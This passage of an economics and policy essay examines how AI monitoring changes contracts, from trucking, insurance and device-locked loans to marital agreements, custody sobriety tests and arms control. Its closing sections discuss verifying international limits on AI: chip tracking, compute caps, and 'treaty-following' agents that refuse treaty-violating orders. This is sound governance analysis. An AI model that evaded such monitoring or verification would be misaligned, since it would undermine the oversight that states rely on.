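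### Does AI centralize control?

The trucking study suggests that if AI can verify more kinds of work, some self-employed people will become employees. Baker and Hubbard thought a similar shift might happen in the building trades, where independent contractors have a reason to look after their own equipment, and was already happening in medicine, as insurers found ways to monitor what doctors did. A self-employed carer is like the owner-driver, except that she looks after a reputation instead of a truck. An agency that could verify her patience would have less need for her to work under her own name. This extrapolates from a device that measured speed and braking, which are much easier to verify than patience.

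*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about knowledge instead of effort. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because so much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. The paper applies his argument to firms.

Suppose the manager of one café in a chain has learned what her neighbourhood likes to eat, and nobody can take that knowledge from her. Like the supplier who owned her machinery, she has more reason to invest if she owns the café's ovens, because she can then carry on without the chain if she falls out with headquarters. Owning the ovens wouldn't help headquarters, because in the model it can't use them well without her knowledge, so it is better that she owns them.

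AI can change this by turning what she knows into data. If a model can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and it can coordinate the cafés with each other. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α,

where λ is how many times more productive an investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of her contribution that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If α is 0.2, central ownership wins whenever coordination makes investments at least 1.6 times as productive, and it may win below that.

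Headquarters also has to be able to process all this information. For N similar cafés, of which headquarters can coordinate only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Suppose there are ten cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only five, λ has to exceed about 2.5. If AI allows it to coordinate all ten, a λ of 1.24 is enough.

In this model, nobody can verify how hard a manager works, even after AI arrives. Central ownership prevails because knowledge has become easier to move, whereas in trucking it prevailed because conduct had become easier to prove. AI could make knowledge easier to move and conduct easier to prove in the same firm.

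Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer some historical evidence. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level", said co-founder Debbi Fields. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today, and other studies link growing concentration to spending on computers. These facts are consistent with the theory. However, most of the growth came before modern AI, and large retailers had other advantages, such as cheaper supplies.

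#### The case for smaller firms

*Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply by Goldfarb, points out that headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to pass on. A restaurant franchise's manual already covers most of what its local managers do, but the franchise keeps skills such as marketing and managing supplies to itself. If AI gave a local owner those skills, her small restaurant could forecast demand and plan its stock as well as a chain does, and she might no longer need the franchise.

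Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also move outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail wherever local decisions depend heavily on each other. Goldfarb replies that a platform can coordinate businesses without owning them, as Amazon's marketplace and Shopify do for online sellers. The 2003 trucking study supports his reply, since better coordination moved trucks away from companies' own fleets. Goldfarb also assumes that AI will be cheap and widely available, and his argument would be much weaker if only a few large firms could afford the best systems.

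### What if AI makes effort harder to verify?

Employees, not just employers, can use AI. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) starts from evidence that AI helps people reach an acceptable standard more than a high one. A chatbot can draft a passable report in minutes, but checking every figure in it may still take an afternoon.

In their model, careful work always produces a good result, while merely passable work produces one with probability q. As in the earlier bonus examples, the employer sees only the result and can't impose fines, so the smallest payment for a good result that secures careful work is

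(c₁ − c₀) / (1 − q)

where c₁ is what careful work costs the worker and c₀ is what passable work costs. AI lowers both costs, but it lowers c₀ by more. The gap between them grows, so the worker is more tempted to do only what is passable, and the employer has to pay more to prevent it.

Suppose a good result is worth 20 to the employer and a bad one is worth nothing. Passable work produces a good result half the time, and the worker could get 1.5 elsewhere.

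| | Before AI | With AI | With AI and verifiable effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the worker of careful work | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Cost to the worker of passable work | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 12 | 16 | 10.5 |
| Work the employer chooses | Careful | Passable | Careful |
| Employer's average profit | 8 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Worker's pay, net of effort | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Once AI arrives, careful work would leave the employer with only 4, so the employer does better to pay a flat 2.5 and accept passable work, which brings in 7.5 on average. Both sides are worse off than before, even though AI makes every kind of work easier. Fahn and colleagues call this a shift from a good job to a bad one, in which the worker has less discretion and earns less.

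An employer who foresaw this would ban AI, but a ban is hard to enforce when employees can use a chatbot on their own phones. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 40 percent of firms had bought subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90 percent of firms were using personal AI tools for work.

The last column of the table shows what a monitor would be worth. If the employer can verify effort, it can pay the worker for being careful, and AI then raises profits, as Fahn and colleagues prove for their model in general. In this example, a monitor would have been worth only 0.5 to the employer before AI, all of it taken from the worker's rent. Once the worker has AI, a monitor is worth 2, none of it at the worker's expense. So AI can make verification both more valuable and more difficult.

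The result depends on AI helping passable work more than careful work. A tool that caught errors as easily as it wrote drafts could narrow the gap between the two. Fahn and colleagues don't test the model directly, but they cite surveys in which many firms report disappointing returns from AI. Managers in those surveys mostly blame problems of organization and execution, which fits the theory but also fits many other explanations. The model more specifically predicts that among workers with poor alternatives, performance pay should become rarer and pay differences within the same job should shrink, even if the tasks stay the same.

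Whether AI repeats what happened in trucking therefore depends on what the employer can measure. A recorder logs a truck's speed accurately even if the driver wants to hide it, but a log of an office worker's typing won't show whether she checked the chatbot's figures or just pasted them in. Service work is somewhere in between. Burger King's headsets can detect whether an employee says thank you. The chain could randomly choose which restaurants get the system, as the researchers did with the minibus owners in Nairobi, to test whether it improves service or changes employees' pay.

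## What could households agree to that they cannot agree to now?

Companies can monitor their customers as well as their workers. A car insurer would charge careful drivers less, but anyone can promise to drive carefully, and the insurer can't see who does. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the first major monitoring programme in American car insurance, using data from 2012 to 2016 on more than a million of the insurer's customers. Customers could agree to have a device in their car track their driving for a short period in return for a possible discount on later premiums. The programme did not use modern AI.

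Drivers who opted in made 30 percent fewer claims during the monitoring than afterwards. This compares the same people at different times, so it suggests they drove more safely because the insurer was watching. After the monitoring ended, they were still less risky than other customers, so the programme had also attracted people who were already careful. This second effect, which economists call *selection*, lets careful people pay less but doesn't prevent accidents.

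Drivers didn't keep up the extra care once the device was gone. But their scores still strongly predicted their later claims, so the insurer had learned something lasting about who was careful.

NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of the study, puts the total gain at about $13 per driver per year, after subtracting rival insurers' lost profits. About two thirds of the gain came from safer driving and the rest from prices that matched each driver's risk more closely.

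Drivers' reluctance to be monitored kept adoption down. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would pay $93 to avoid monitoring, perhaps to protect their privacy or because careful driving takes effort. Suppose an insurer charges everyone $700, but a careful driver would pay $620 if her price reflected her risk. If she dislikes monitoring as much as the average customer, saving $80 isn't enough to persuade her. An AI camera could also prove that she never looks at her phone, but she might dislike a camera even more than a tracker. As careful drivers opt in, the price for everyone else may rise, which puts pressure on them to join.

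Letting drivers take their monitoring scores to other insurers leaves consumers worse off in Jin and Vasserman's simulation. The insurer offers large discounts to get people to sign up for monitoring, and it recovers the cost later by keeping part of what it saves on safe drivers. If rivals could see the scores, they could win over those drivers without having paid for the data, so the insurer would collect less data. Monitored drivers would pay lower premiums, but fewer drivers would be monitored. This result might not hold if drivers' own phones collected the data, because no insurer would have a large investment to recover.

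### When the breach is easy to prove but hard to punish

An insurer that learns who drives badly can charge them more. But a lender, who always knows when a borrower has missed a payment, may be unable to do anything about it. In rural Uganda, finding a borrower's home and repossessing her belongings can cost more than the belongings are worth.

In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024) tested a cheaper penalty with Fenix International, a company that sold small solar systems on credit. Each system could power lamps and a radio and charge phones, and Fenix could switch it off remotely until the customer paid. Once customers had paid for the system, Fenix could use it again to secure a cash loan for school fees. The details below come mostly from a working paper of the same title (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021).

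The loan was for about $81. Borrowers paid a deposit of $13 and then owed 100 daily payments of less than a dollar each. The researchers randomly divided 3,300 interested customers into four groups:

- Fenix offered the first group a loan and warned that it would lock their solar system if they fell behind.
- It offered the second group the same loan without the lock.
- It offered the third group the loan with the lock, but told those who accepted that it wouldn't use the lock after all.
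- It made no offer to the fourth group.

The third group makes it possible to separate selection from moral hazard. Borrowers in the first and third groups had all accepted a loan with a lock, but only the first group faced one, so any difference in their repayment should come from the threat of losing power. The second and third groups both borrowed without a lock, but the third group had accepted one, so a difference in repayment between them comes from who took the loan.

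When the loan came with a lock, 44 percent of customers took it, compared with 51 percent when it didn't. After 200 days, 66 percent of borrowers with a lock had repaid in full, compared with 47 percent of those without. Roughly two thirds of this 19-point gap came from the threat of the lock and one third from differences in who took the loan, although the estimate of the second effect was too imprecise to rule out zero. Those differences would probably matter more among new customers, because everyone in the trial had already paid off one loan.

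In the published paper, the lock raised the lender's annual return by 49 percentage points. But in the working paper, even the loans with locks lost money on average. For the trial, Fenix had lent larger sums and accepted riskier customers than usual. Its ordinary school-fee loans, which also used the lock, were profitable. So even with the lock, Fenix still had to choose its borrowers carefully.

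The families also benefited. Among households with three school-aged children, a loan offer raised the share of children in school from 88 to 91 percent and increased spending on schooling by about a quarter. The researchers found no sign that the loans damaged household finances.

#### How harsh should the lock be?

In the working paper's model, a household that has the money repays if

λv + w ≥ p,

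where p is the payment, v is what the device is worth to the household, λ is the share of that value the lock takes away, and w is what the household gains by staying on good terms with the lender. Suppose p is 10, v is 8 and w is 3. Without a lock, λ is zero and the household doesn't repay, because 3 is less than 10. With a complete lock, the left side comes to 11 and it does. A lock that takes away half the device's value brings the left side only to 7, which isn't enough.

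A household with no money can't repay however harsh the lock is, and a harsher lock only makes it worse off. The lender gains nothing directly from cutting off a family's power, whereas a lender that repossesses a car can sell it. In the trial, the typical household with a locked loan went without power for 50 of the first 200 days. On some of those days, it may have preferred to save the money, since paying would have restored the power.

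Gertler, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, studied this trade-off in an experiment with about 30,000 customers of a Mexican lender that locks smartphones. They estimate that access to the loans was worth as much to customers as a 3.4 percent rise in income, compared with having no way to borrow for a phone. The lender earned between 143 and 201 percent a year. If competition had cut this to 25 percent, the loans would have been worth as much as a 6 percent rise in income.

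In their model, it is better to wait longer before locking the phone, but then to lock it completely. For the safest borrowers, waiting until they had missed ten weekly payments would increase the gain by 10 to 15 percent. Disabling only some of the phone's functions would reduce the gain, because borrowers would have less reason to repay and the lender would charge more.

From January 2027, rules from the Reserve Bank of India (2026) will require both a delay and a weaker lock. A commercial bank must wait until a loan is 30 days overdue before restricting the device, and must then do so gradually. It must leave incoming calls, texts and emergency functions available, and the borrower must still be able to use the device for work. The bank must lift the restrictions within an hour of payment and owes 250 rupees for each hour of a wrongful lock. The Mexican estimates support the delay but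 not the weaker lock, though a regulator also has to consider emergencies and mistakes.

The Indian rules allow a bank to lock a phone only to recover the loan that paid for it. An Indian bank therefore couldn't offer a phone version of the Ugandan loan, in which borrowers secure a new loan with a device they already own.

None of these loans needed AI, because a missed payment is easy to prove. AI could let companies use locks to enforce other promises, such as keeping a leased machine in good condition. Payment records are seldom wrong, but an AI model looking for a rare kind of misuse could lock out many innocent people.

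### Why proof may not help within a family

If the elderly man hires a carer, he has an ordinary employment contract with her, and the difficulty is proving that she broke it. If his daughter looks after him instead and makes the same promise, a court may say there is no contract to enforce, however good the proof.

The classic English example of an unenforceable promise between spouses is *Balfour v. Balfour* (1919). In 1916, a civil engineer returned to his post in Ceylon while his wife stayed in England on her doctor's advice. He promised her £30 a month until she could join him. The marriage later broke down, and she sued for the money. Nobody disputed her account of what the couple had said. She won at first but lost in the Court of Appeal because the judges decided that the couple had never intended to make a legally binding agreement.

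One of the judges, Lord Justice Atkin, thought the courts would have to grow a hundredfold if they enforced ordinary household promises. AI arbitration might ease that worry. But his main reason was that spouses never meant such promises to create legal rights. He rejected the idea that they have these rights and are merely reluctant to use them, and he described the home as "a domain into which the King's writ does not seek to run".

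Another judge in the case accepted that spouses could make a binding contract if they did so expressly. A couple today could put in writing that they intend to be bound, but a court might still refuse to enforce the agreement.

In *In re Marriage of Mehren & Dargan* (2004), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to forfeit his share of certain property if he used drugs again. He had a long history of cocaine addiction and wanted to return to the family home, and the couple signed the agreement before a notary. He relapsed, and when his wife filed for divorce, she claimed the property. California has no-fault divorce, which means that neither spouse's misconduct affects how a court ends the marriage and divides the property. To enforce the agreement, a judge would have had to decide whether the husband had taken drugs. The law was meant to avoid that kind of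 inquiry, so even a perfect drug test wouldn't have changed the outcome.

The wife claimed the property only as part of the divorce, although she could have demanded it as soon as he relapsed. The court also observed that couples generally sign marital contracts expecting never to invoke them. Spouses who still hope to save the marriage have a good reason not to sue, and once they give up hope, they are no longer trying to secure the promised behaviour. The threat of a lawsuit may still deter a breach, but only if the other spouse believes they would follow through.

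Proof matters more in other states. In *Thomas L. Lloyd v. Anna Cristina Niceta* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland enforced a husband's promise to pay $7 million if he committed adultery, up to the value of his half of certain assets. The Hawai‘i Supreme Court (2022) had refused to enforce an agreement that gave a wife most of the couple's joint assets if her husband had an affair or physically harmed her. The rulings differed because Maryland law at the time still allowed divorce on fault grounds, including adultery.

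The Maryland agreement required the wife to prove a breach only on the balance of probabilities, so evidence from a monitor might have helped her. The couple had also listed things that are easier to prove than an affair, such as keeping a secret email, phone or credit card account. The husband had inherited millions and had two lawyers advising him, whereas most couples couldn't back a promise with a penalty of that size.

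### Sobriety and custody

Courts have a clearer reason to want evidence about family life when they decide where a child will live, because a judge has to find out whether each parent can look after the child safely. Proof that would be irrelevant to dividing the property can matter a great deal here. But the court isn't bound by what the parents agreed. In Maryland, for instance, a judge can change any term about a child's care if that would be better for the child.

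Remote alcohol testing is the best example. Soberlink's system combines alcohol tests with facial recognition to confirm who is taking the test, detects tampering and reports results in real time. A court can order the tests, or a parent can volunteer to take them, according to Soberlink's *Alcohol Abuse in Child Custody Cases*. A page from the NCJFCJ, an American council of juvenile and family court judges, presents remote monitoring as an alternative to supervised visits or no visits at all.

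A father who has stopped drinking may be unable to convince his former wife or a judge that he will be sober on Saturday, so he might see his children only under supervision. Regular tests make a new agreement possible, in which he provides evidence that he is sober in return for time alone with his children. He doesn't need savings to make the promise credible, because he stands to lose that time.

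A promise of "no alcohol while the children are with you" also leaves much less to argue about than a promise to "be a good father". But a sober parent can still be neglectful, and a parent can pass a scheduled test and then drink. Soberlink's claims are marketing and don't show whether monitoring makes children safer or parents drink less.

Parents can also turn a private understanding into a court order. In a Louisiana Court of Appeal case (2025) about a father's drinking, the parents settled terms with a hearing officer in November 2023. Eight days later, the trial court signed the terms as a *consent judgment*, a court order based on the parties' own agreement. Unlike an earlier set of terms, these didn't expressly require anyone to supervise the father's time with the children. The arrangement was binding, but the parents could revise it as circumstances changed.

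Frequent tests need a sensible rule about errors. Suppose a parent takes 200 tests a year and never drinks, and each test has a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly detecting alcohol. The chance of at least one false alarm during the year is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If an order ended his visits after a single positive result, he would probably lose them to a false alarm within a year. Requiring a second test after any positive result would cut the chance of a confirmed false alarm to about 0.5 percent, unless something like mouthwash set off both tests.

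### Money, housework and care

Many promises between spouses are relational contracts, which don't need evidence that would satisfy a judge. The most useful monitor in a marriage might therefore be one that shows a partner something they couldn't see before, such as the other's income or spending.

Knowing more about a partner's finances doesn't always lead to better agreements, however. In an experiment the economist Nava Ashraf published in 2009, married people in the Philippines decided what to do with a sum of money. When the choice was private, men put the money into their own accounts. When their wives would find out, men tended to commit it to spending that benefited themselves, so it was no longer there to argue over. Men put the money into their wives' accounts only when the couple had to discuss the decision first. An app that only reported one partner's income to the other might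 have the same effect as letting the wives find out. A couple would probably do better to agree on a savings target first and then use the app to check whether they had met it.

Housework is harder to monitor. A camera could record who washed the dishes, but not who noticed that the children needed new shoes. The couple may also disagree about how clean the kitchen should be, and a tally of hours wouldn't settle that. If each believes they do most of the work, AI might still help by producing a rough record of who did what.

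A more promising use is an agreement between adult siblings about caring for a parent. Suppose a daughter would have to give up a $40,000-a-year job to live with her elderly father, and this would save her brother $60,000 a year in care-home fees. Hold-up could stop her from resigning, because her brother might offer her only $30,000 once she can't easily get her job back. Their father would then go into a home, even though both siblings would prefer that she care for him.

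They could instead sign a contract in which the brother agrees to pay her $50,000 a year to live there and both state that they intend it to be legally binding. Each would be $10,000 better off. He could put the money in escrow, and a simple door sensor or phone log could show that she had spent each night at the house. This agreement wouldn't need advanced AI, because payment wouldn't depend on whether she was patient. But the siblings would have to decide beforehand what happens when she is ill, takes a holiday or can no longer manage.

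### When a partner controls the monitor

A driver who dislikes tracking can refuse it and still buy insurance. If a husband asks his wife to share her location, refusing may make her look guilty, and her only real alternative to agreeing may be to leave. If she has no money of her own, she may agree to almost anything. Her consent is therefore much weaker evidence that she benefits than a driver's decision to accept tracking for a discount.

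The husband in the Maryland case argued that such penalties would make spousal abuse worse. The lower courts rejected his claim that his wife had pressured him into signing, and his wealth and lawyers make the case a poor guide to more vulnerable couples. The ban on secret email, phone and credit card accounts closed off ways for him to hide an affair, but for someone with a violent partner, a secret phone may be the only safe way to call for help, and a hidden account the only way to save enough to leave. A monitor that detects secret accounts would expose them in both cases, because it can't determine why someone opened one.

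Even accurate evidence can strengthen the partner who already has more power. A controlling husband could use a precise record of his wife's spending to demand an explanation for every purchase. He wouldn't need a court to do this, so a judge's refusal to recognise the agreement would give her little protection.

The Indian rules on locked phones forbid banks from looking at the borrower's messages, photos or location. A couple would have to write such limits for themselves. They could limit the monitor to checking one fact, apply it equally to both partners and set a date for it to stop. Letting either partner switch it off at any time would protect a frightened partner, but it would also let a partner avoid detection by switching it off before breaking the promise. In custody cases, a judge can decide who receives the results and when the testing ends. A couple who want to stay together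 could ask a counsellor to make those decisions, preferably after speaking to each of them alone.

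## What could states agree to if compliance were easier to check?

Parents can ask a judge to enforce a custody settlement, but no court can make a nuclear state scrap missiles banned by a treaty it signed. A state that catches another cheating has to respond itself, by leaving the treaty, building weapons of its own, imposing sanctions or even attacking. A treaty between rivals is therefore a relational contract, which the parties keep only while they expect to gain from it.

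A monitor's findings have to convince only the government that would retaliate, not a judge. But they have to reach that government in time, because a state that cheats for long enough may gain an advantage that no response can undo.

### How quickly must a state catch a cheater?

Suppose a state gains g in every period in which it cheats unnoticed. After T periods, its rival finds out and retaliates, which costs the cheater l in every later period, for ever. If d is what one unit of benefit next period is worth today, complying pays when

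g(1 − dᵀ) < l dᵀ.

The left side represents the gains before discovery and the right side the losses afterwards. If g is 2, l is 1 and d is 0.9, they compare as follows:

| Periods before discovery | Gains from cheating | Losses from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The state complies if its rival would discover the cheating within three periods, and cheats if discovery would take four. If a period is a year, a monitor that cuts the delay from four years to three can make a treaty possible. Cutting it from three years to one would add only a safety margin in case the temptation, g, grows. If g were 4, the rival would have to discover the cheating within two periods, and if g were 20, even one period would be too long.

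In practice, discovery is partly a matter of luck. If the monitor has a chance p of exposing the cheating in each period, complying pays when

p > g(1 − d) / (l d),

which is about 22 percent with the same figures. A monitor could miss the violation three times out of four and still deter it, as long as the cheater has to keep cheating from one period to the next.

False alarms are a bigger danger. Suppose a monitor has a 2 percent chance each month of wrongly reporting a violation, and the parties withdraw at the first report. Even if both comply, the treaty has less than an even chance of lasting three years. States therefore need somewhere to raise a suspicion before they act on it. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a joint commission for this purpose.

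### Counting missiles from space

New START, which came into force in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers each, and 1,550 deployed warheads each. To check the number of warheads on a missile, inspectors chose one, had their hosts show them its front end under a cover, and counted the bumps in the cover. Inspections had already stopped when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

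A few months before the treaty was due to expire, *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed an interim agreement, formal or informal, that would keep the treaty's limits and replace the inspectors with satellites. Each country would also help the other observe it by satellite, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images with little help. Digging a silo the size of an American Minuteman's leaves about 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole. In 2021, independent researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 new silos, as Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*. They found the fields by looking for the inflatable domes that China had put over the construction work, partly to hide it.

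People made those discoveries, and AI would mostly help them keep up with the number of images. Some companies can now photograph the whole globe every day in enough detail to show objects half a metre across. Morić and Korda propose using an algorithm to find, classify and count bombers in radar images, which satellites can take at night and through cloud. When the sky cleared, the system would use a sharper camera to read the codes painted on the same planes. They illustrate this with images of a Russian air base, but images of one base aren't enough to show how often the algorithm would miscount.

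Most of the other checks depend on cooperation:

| What the other side wants to know | What the host would do | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does a silo hold a missile? | Open the door while a satellite passes | Whether the object inside is real |
| How many bombers and mobile launchers are there? | Paint codes on them and leave them in view at their bases | How many launchers are out on patrol |
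| How many warheads does a missile carry? | Uncover its front end | Which of the visible re-entry vehicles hold nuclear warheads |
| Have stored warheads moved? | Put sand, chains or reflectors on the roads, and concrete blocks at the gates | Whether a few have left unnoticed |

Loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites would have to pass more often than that to be sure of seeing it. Image quality also limits what satellites can show. In one commercial photograph, the bumps inside a submarine's open missile tubes could be either missiles or watertight seals. Government satellites can see far more detail. A secret photograph that President Trump tweeted in 2019 showed details as small as 10 centimetres.

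Satellites can't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy. But a state normally has no reason to show more warheads than it has, so the number of visible re-entry vehicles sets an upper limit on the number of warheads. Alternatively, the parties could agree to count each type of missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads, as New START did when it counted every heavy bomber as carrying one. This is the same compromise as tying Hart's royalties to sales.

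SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited missile launchers and bombers without using inspectors. The US Senate never ratified it because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries observed its terms until 1986. They used satellites and other intelligence to check each other's compliance, and agreed not to hide their weapons from each other's satellites.

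In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in "any large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". It concluded this without inspectors or open silos, though "large-scale" leaves room for smaller violations. Morić and Korda point out that inspectors rarely catch violations directly. A state's refusal to open a silo on request may be more revealing than any photograph.

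Both cases are better evidence for limits on launchers than for limits on warheads. New silos take years to build, so a rival has time to notice and respond. But both countries could load hundreds of spare warheads onto existing missiles, perhaps doubling the number of deployed warheads within a few years.

#### What happened when New START expired

The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump turned this down. The American government wanted a new kind of agreement that would include China. Lewis and Stein's podcast that week, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

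On 19 November, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not agree on any limits and have not begun negotiating them. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, wants the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to start by freezing the size of their nuclear forces. Satellites could check much of a freeze on launchers, because a new silo is easier to spot than an extra warhead.

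In 2026, governments were not ready to use satellites to check agreements, although the technology was available. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have always been political, and they expect the same for AI. They still advise doing the technical work early, because a political opening may be short.

### Could states check limits on AI?

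In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

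*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work. The pledge would be very hard to check. A log might show that an officer pressed "approve", but not whether the officer had thought about the decision or had time to. Rivals would also have to examine each other's weapons to see the log.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. It compares several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. It finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles, but that states could probably check rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

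One such scheme would require states to build two things. The first is special-purpose hardware, installed in data centres, to record what the chips are doing. The second is a data centre that both sides have checked and trust, where software could examine those records without revealing them to either government. Harack and colleagues think this needs major investment but no speculative advance in technology. Nobody has yet tested the whole system between two rival governments.

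#### A draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft one possible agreement in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop the development of such AI until it could be done safely.

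The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover even some older models.

To check this, governments would find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory and watch how owners use them. This is practical because few companies make the chips and training a leading model takes thousands of them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen of these powerful Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

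The cap works by giving inspectors more time. Suppose each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half an H100's rated speed at a common level of precision. Sixteen chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold, but four years to reach the upper one. A secret site with 1,600 chips, costing about $50 million, would reach the upper threshold in two weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to find such a site before the training began, or at least before anyone could use the finished model.

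At first, inspectors would have physical access to the chips. This part rests on the firmest ground, because it needs access more than invention. The draft's other parts depend on things that are harder to count on:

- Tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later reduce the need for inspectors, but engineers still have to develop them.
- Governments would have to find chips that companies have already sold, using purchase records, electricity use, informants and spies. They can't be sure how many they have missed.
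- The draft bans research that would make training more efficient, because better methods would let developers do more with the same number of operations. A new idea can fit in a notebook, and inspectors who confirm that a data centre is only running existing models may not know whether those models are doing the banned research.

Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it at the time, but warned that further progress could weaken it. They also accepted that inspections could leak secrets and that the political will did not exist. Scher also co-wrote the other study, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that states could check such limits.

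The draft also combines two kinds of checking that Panda separates. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other's arsenals. A data centre could need both, since the same chips could serve a hospital and an army on the same day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that when civilian and military uses look alike, states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections.

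### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

States could deploy AI systems that won't break the rules, instead of watching each other's systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a particular treaty. For example, if two states had agreed not to attack each other's power grids, one state's agent would refuse an order to break into the other's grid control systems.

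The article presents this as a self-enforcing promise that might need less intrusive monitoring. It resembles the Airlock in proof-carrying contracts, which blocks a forbidden action before it happens. But the other state would still have to know that the agents follow the treaty, that nobody has modified them, and that the government has no other agents without the restriction. A government could also give the forbidden order to a person. The proposal therefore replaces checking what a state does with checking all the software it uses, which may be easier only if AI agents do most of the state's work.

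The technical evidence is still thin. Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war, but training a model on a law doesn't ensure that its output will comply with that law under pressure from a user.

The parties also have to decide how an agent should interpret the treaty, especially where diplomats left the wording vague on purpose. The article considers the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties and special rules with their own arbitrators. It also argues that international law should treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, since a government could otherwise blame a violation on its software.

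### Can a leading state promise restraint?

The detection-delay condition assumes that the victim can still retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what happens if it can't. If AI gave the United States a large enough advantage to destroy rival governments without fear of reprisal, a rival that saw this coming might attack first. To prevent that, the United States would want to promise never to use its advantage in this way.

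In terms of the condition, g would be enormous and l close to zero, so no monitor could be fast enough. Even with perfect evidence of the broken promise, the wronged state could no longer do anything about it.

Patell and Guest identify two further problems. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that has since become far richer and stronger. And even sincere leaders today can't guarantee what their successors will do, or what they themselves will do once they have that much power. A public promise gives little assurance, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

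Stronger options would make the attack difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. The government could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour, or use hardware to keep models from gaining certain abilities. More speculative ideas include placing something valuable in escrow. Each would need its own form of proof, so monitoring might help more with verifying these measures than with catching a violation afterwards.

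The promise can prevent a war even if the rival doesn't fully believe it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 60 percent chance that it would then use that advantage to destroy the rival. The overall risk of destruction is 36 percent. If the rival rates the harm from being destroyed at 100, and the harm from attacking now, which would remove the danger, at 30, it attacks. If the promise lowers the second chance to 40 percent, the overall risk falls to 24 percent and the rival is better off waiting. Patell and Guest make this point in general terms, and add that many experts doubt AI could ever provide such an advantage.

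### When inspections reveal too much

An inspector who visits an air base to look for banned missiles also learns how well the base is guarded. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspections have to reveal enough to reassure the rival, but not so much that they help it win a war.

They study a model in which one state might secretly arm and the other might monitor it. The first state keeps its promise if

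d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

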